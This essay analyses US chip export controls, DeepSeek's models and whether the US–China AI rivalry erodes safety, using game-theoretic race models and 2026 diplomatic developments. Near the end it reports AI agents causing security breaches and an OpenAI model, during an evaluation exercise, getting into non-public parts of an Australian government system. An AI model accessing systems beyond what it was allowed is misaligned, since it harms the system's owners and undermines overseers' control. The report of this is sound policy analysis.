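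The final run did cost little, though. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, the training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, calculations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which uses all its weights for every token, took more than eleven times as many. DeepSeek also used shorter numbers for some of the arithmetic and kept its chips busier. American researchers soon reproduced some of the results, according to CSIS.

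Da Silva and colleagues wrote that the controls had left DeepSeek with chips half as powerful as the unrestricted ones. That overstates the handicap, because DeepSeek's H800 chips were slower only in their connections to other chips. Washington had expected that redesigning a chip for China would take years, CSIS reports, but Nvidia could turn an A100 into the A800, the H800's predecessor, by blowing tiny fuses built into the chip.

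DeepSeek may have had other chips too. High-Flyer owned more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the controls began. SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous sources, estimated that the two companies held a further 50,000 chips in early 2025, including 10,000 banned H100s, which DeepSeek would have good reason to hide. But many of V3's design choices make sense only as ways around a slow connection, which is good evidence that it was trained on H800s, though it doesn't prove that DeepSeek used them for all its work.

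OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Early versions of DeepSeek's model sometimes identified themselves as ChatGPT. CSIS considers the evidence quite strong, but a model could also learn to call itself ChatGPT from the large amount of ChatGPT-written text on the web.

Chinese companies kept releasing models after R1. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, and the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July. DeepSeek followed with V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. TrendForce, cited by DW, estimated that Chinese models had about 15% of the world market by late 2025. DeepSeek's next big model took longer, and Patel and colleagues blamed the delay on DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips for training. They said most of DeepSeek's answers still came from Western hardware.

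### Whether the controls backfired

Da Silva and colleagues concluded that DeepSeek confirmed many experts' view that the sanctions had only made Chinese companies more innovative and efficient. The Brussels think tank Bruegel wrote at the time that the controls "appear ineffective". Angela Zhang, a law professor in California, argued that the United States "has inadvertently spurred" Chinese innovation.

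CSIS accepts that DeepSeek worked on efficiency, particularly the kinds that suit an H800. But American companies were also pursuing efficiency, although they faced no sanctions, and High-Flyer had been obsessed with it before the controls existed. American companies can also copy DeepSeek's published methods and apply them to far more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, didn't seem to think the controls had helped. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said in July 2024; the problem was the ban on advanced chips.

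CSIS also points out that R1 was a poor test of the policy, since DeepSeek had trained its base model on chips that Washington had allowed Nvidia to sell. This argument was good in early 2025 but gets weaker with each new Chinese model. Those models are not clean tests either, though, because Chinese companies have kept using H20s, smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad.

People who say the controls backfired may mean that China now builds more chips because of them, which is probably true of Huawei. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei spent almost nothing on chipmaking equipment in 2022 and $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Beijing wanted its own chips long before Huawei's spending rose, but the timing of the increase is unlikely to be a coincidence.

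A ban on Nvidia's chips, however, sends customers to Huawei, while a ban on chipmaking machines and memory limits what Huawei can sell them. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei would produce more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for all the dies SMIC could make. They took Huawei's factories and customers as given, but Huawei might never have had the customers to justify such an expansion if Chinese companies could have bought Nvidia's best chips all along.

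The controls have not given China more computing power, so the backfire claim fails on that point. Even if they were responsible for every Ascend chip Huawei makes, its 2026 output would replace only about 4% of Nvidia's. If Cambricon met its target with chips as good as the average Ascend, the two companies together would reach about 5%. Nvidia says China brought in between a fifth and a quarter of its data-centre revenue before the controls. Without them, Chinese companies would surely have bought more than 5% of Nvidia's chips. CSIS adds that, because Nvidia couldn't meet demand, many of those sales would have left American customers with fewer chips.

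Smuggling and foreign data centres reduce the loss by an unknown amount. In *L’azzardo cinese di Jensen Huang*, Emont, Woo and colleagues (2026) describe a construction site in Senawang, Malaysia, about the size of eighty football pitches, and place sites like it at the centre of the Nvidia scandal. They report that Chinese companies got around the American limits for years.

The critics' best remaining evidence is that Chinese models are only some months behind the leading American ones, a much smaller gap than in chips. Published methods and distillation probably explain part of that, since both let a company match an advance for less than the first developer spent. But a company also needs chips to serve its users. DeepSeek had to stop accepting new sign-ups soon after R1 made it famous. It blamed cyberattacks, while CSIS thinks it had run out of computing power.

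## Does the rivalry push AI safety aside?

No signed article by Fulterer on AI risk has turned up either, so it is unknown whether Fulterer thinks the rivalry makes AI more dangerous. Many people who work on AI safety think it does. Their case, the race argument, runs roughly like this:

1. American and Chinese leaders think that coming second in AI would be worse than an accident with it.
2. Because they think so, developers cut testing short and governments weaken safety rules.
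3. Export controls on chips strengthen the fear of coming second.
4. So the rivalry makes AI less safe.

An accident here can mean anything from a model breaking into a computer system to people losing control of AI altogether. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they found it unacceptable to lag behind a rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers an explanation. A catastrophe would hit both countries, whoever caused it. A government that expects the other to press ahead faces the danger whether or not it stops, so the danger doesn't affect its decision. That reasoning fails if one country's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely, as it would if two reckless projects are more dangerous than one.

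### How bad it would be to come second

Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, on the most extreme form of this fear. Sheehan says the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that if China gets superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) first, it could demolish American cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States subservient for good. Sheehan accepts that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would gain from joint restraint but neither wants to hold back alone. But he doubts that superintelligence would give China such a decisive advantage, and he says people who work on nuclear security find it very hard to believe in one. Their doubts are reasonable, since a country with missile submarines at sea can retaliate even after a devastating attack, and an attacker would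 have to trust a very new AI system to find every submarine.

*The Real Stakes of the AI Race* adds that no government or company has a clear vision of what winning would look like. Even so, the belief that a rival is about to win can frighten people. The race argument also doesn't depend on fears as extreme as Bessent's, because a much milder dislike of losing can have the same effect.

### A race between two teams

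Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

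Take two teams that know each other's capability. The follower can still win, but only if its safety level is below the leader's by more than the leader's advantage in capability, the lead. If the leader's safety level is s, a follower that undercuts it has at most an s − lead chance of building an AI that works. A follower that stays behind gets s × (1 − e), the leader's chance of success times what that success is worth to the follower. It has no reason to undercut as long as staying behind is worth at least as much. Solving for s gives the most caution the leader can afford:

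leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

The safety level can't go above 1. Some examples:

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 75% |

Tripling the lead from 0.2 to 0.6 lets the leader triple its safety level. But when the lead is small, the race is dangerous even between fairly friendly teams. At an enmity of 0.4, the chance of disaster is still 50%, even though both teams would much rather lose the race than have a disaster.

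Both sides in the dispute over chip controls can use this formula. Supporters can say that the controls widen the American lead, so American developers can be more cautious. Opponents can say that the controls make the two countries more hostile, which cancels that benefit. In the model, the controls reduce the danger only if the lead grows by a larger percentage than enmity does. If the lead goes from 0.2 to 0.25 while enmity goes from 0.8 to 1, both rise by 25 percent and the danger stays the same.

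Armstrong and colleagues' model slightly favours the supporters, because it leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. Enmity of 0.8 can therefore rise by only a quarter, to 1, while the lead can double or triple. But the lead in the formula is in AI models, and the controls may have widened that lead much less than the lead in chips.

The model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so it doesn't matter how careless the loser is. But a developer in second place can release a dangerous system too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players took more risks when they fell behind, which would be an argument against a policy of keeping China behind. The evidence is thin, though, because the finding came from exploratory analysis, the race was short, and the risk fell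 on the player who took it. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment could not compare racing with developing alone.

### What caution costs

Even a frightened government has little reason to skip precautions that take almost no time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves researchers less time to make systems safe at each level of capability, because developers move on to the next level sooner. It also argues that competition draws people and AI labour away from safety work.

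Scott Alexander, an American blogger, has replied that safety rules would slow AI development too little to decide the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers a way to check this by modeling the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, companies put half of their computing power into making models more capable and 5% into safety, and the period lasts 18 months. In Gan's formula, doubling the safety share by moving five percentage points from capability research adds about 18 days. Even halving the share for capability research adds only about four months, because computing power keeps growing and a slower company has more of it at each later stage.

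So Alexander seems to be right about modest precautions, but they may not reduce the risk much. Gan takes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, putting a quarter of all computing power into safety lowers this only to 53.6%. A shared rule on the pace of research lowers it to 4.1% but stretches the 18 months to 69. A country that leads by a few months can take the extra 18 days and stay ahead, but if it took an extra four years, its rival would overtake it unless the rival slowed down too.

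These numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan also set the strength of the commercial competition so that the model's companies would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore can't show that real companies race this hard. It is more useful for comparing policies.

The model has three companies competing for a commercial prize, and all three could be American. If every Chinese developer stopped work tomorrow, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still compete for customers, and each would still worry about slowing down alone. That makes it hard to blame the race on China. The rivalry between the countries does harm mainly by giving American companies and officials a reason to reject a rule that would bind all of those companies.

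Thompson often hears people in the industry argue that America can't slow down because China won't. That conclusion goes too far, because American companies could together use part of their lead for testing and still be ahead, although a lead of some months doesn't leave much time for it.

### Whether China is racing too

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the two countries follow different AI strategies. Turowski draws a similar distinction in *The Cold War Over AI*, writing that American companies concentrate on building the most powerful models, while China concentrates on using AI throughout its economy. Sheehan points to "AI+", China's biggest AI policy of recent years, which aims to add AI to manufacturing, scientific research and other fields. Georg Diez discussed whether only the United States wants to race in an article for the Swiss weekly *WOZ* in September 2026.

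That contrast has become harder to defend. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly everything. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another Washington think tank, says that Moonshot has the same goal. He thinks Chinese developers see themselves as fast followers who can use American work on safety and security. If he is right, they are racing while relying on American developers to be careful.

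Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, found much the same attitude among Chinese engineers and AI safety specialists. They told Lin they knew about the existential risks but saw loss of control as an American problem for now, and were much more concerned with catching up. Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, told journalists that Chinese AI might not yet be powerful enough to cause the catastrophes that American companies fear. This is not very reassuring, because Chinese models are only some months behind American ones. Lin also reports that AI agents from both American and Chinese laboratories had caused a series of security breaches over the previous two months.

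Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, describes the same prisoner's dilemma, but between companies. He writes the low-level code that makes chips run models efficiently, and expects AI to do this as well as he can within a year. In a blog post that Zhang (2026) translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, he said that other companies would carry on if he stopped, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

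Liu distrusts Anthropic and OpenAI and wants the best AI to be open and cheap for everyone. Gan's model gives some support to openness. If every company published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. But this works only if every company publishes, because one that does so alone mostly helps its rivals.

Chinese officials worry about AI, but mainly about dangers other than loss of control. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, that ranked threats to social stability, such as deepfakes and influence operations, first and cyber threats second. The essay did not mention human extinction. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down,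 blacking out the internet and detaining the people responsible. Chinese officials may never have shared the worry about loss of control, so the rivalry may explain less of their lack of interest in it than the race argument implies.

More than 85% of Chinese respondents consider AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with under 45% of Americans, according to *Boarding China's Last Bus* (Qian, 2026). On the surface, these polls fit the picture of a relaxed China, but Qian warns against reading them as enthusiasm. She argues that people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s learned that adapting was the only permissible response to upheaval. Liu's post sounds more like this kind of adaptation than like optimism.

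### Calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed slowing AI development, and his rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Their statements fit the race argument quite well, although the leaders in a simple race would not make them. Each of them can support a joint slowdown and still refuse to slow down alone.

Their proposal got a poor reception in China. The foreign ministry's spokesman urged people not to spread threat scenarios, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *China kritisiert Warnung von Techbossen vor KI-Entwicklung* (2026). *Global Times*, a state newspaper, linked Amodei's warnings to his demand for tighter chip controls. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Lin that the proposal looked hypocritical to China, which believes the controls Amodei supports are already slowing it down.

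Ng's remark is good evidence that the controls make it harder for Americans to win Chinese support for a slowdown. It is much weaker evidence that they make Chinese developers less careful, because a company can resent Amodei and still test its models thoroughly.

President Trump dismissed the warnings as a sick conspiracy, but on 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before because each company still gains as much by speeding up. A statement by Trump is the most direct evidence from 2026 linking the rivalry to weaker rules. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay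 clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

On 12 June, the same government had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. Lawfare, a legal website, wrote in October that Washington now had, in practice, a licensing system for AI models. An administration that thought any delay would let China win would hardly have kept a leading American company's best models off the market for 19 days. But an order under the export controls could itself have been part of the rivalry. It also applied to finished models and did not stop Anthropic from developing the next ones.

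### Talks between Washington and Beijing

As Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan wanted the largest possible American lead in chips. He now argues for closer cooperation with China, citing the dangers of military escalation, terrorist misuse and economic shocks in *AI risks* (Sullivan 2026). *Der falsche Wettlauf*, an article in the German *IPG-Journal* in September 2026, also argues for cooperation. Sullivan's two positions are compatible if a country can keep its lead and still talk to its rival, which both governments have roughly been trying to do.

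Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September, Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. He kept the chip controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The two presidents then met in Washington and agreed to set up a dialogue and an alert channel. The summit still ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The plans involve no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

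The chip controls have not prevented these talks. Washington tightened the controls two days before the summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, where Trump and Xi planned to take the dialogue further. But the talks have stayed on subjects that don't require either country to slow down.

Former officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such insight is dangerous because a team that learns its rival is close behind cuts its precautions. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and 67% if both teams know both. But if the contact also halved their enmity, the chance would fall to 42%. Talks can therefore be worth the risk if they build enough trust. Exchanging test methods also reveals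 less than exchanging test results.

Neither government has yet said publicly who would staff the alert channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. It is unclear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing if the model had got into a Chinese government system instead.
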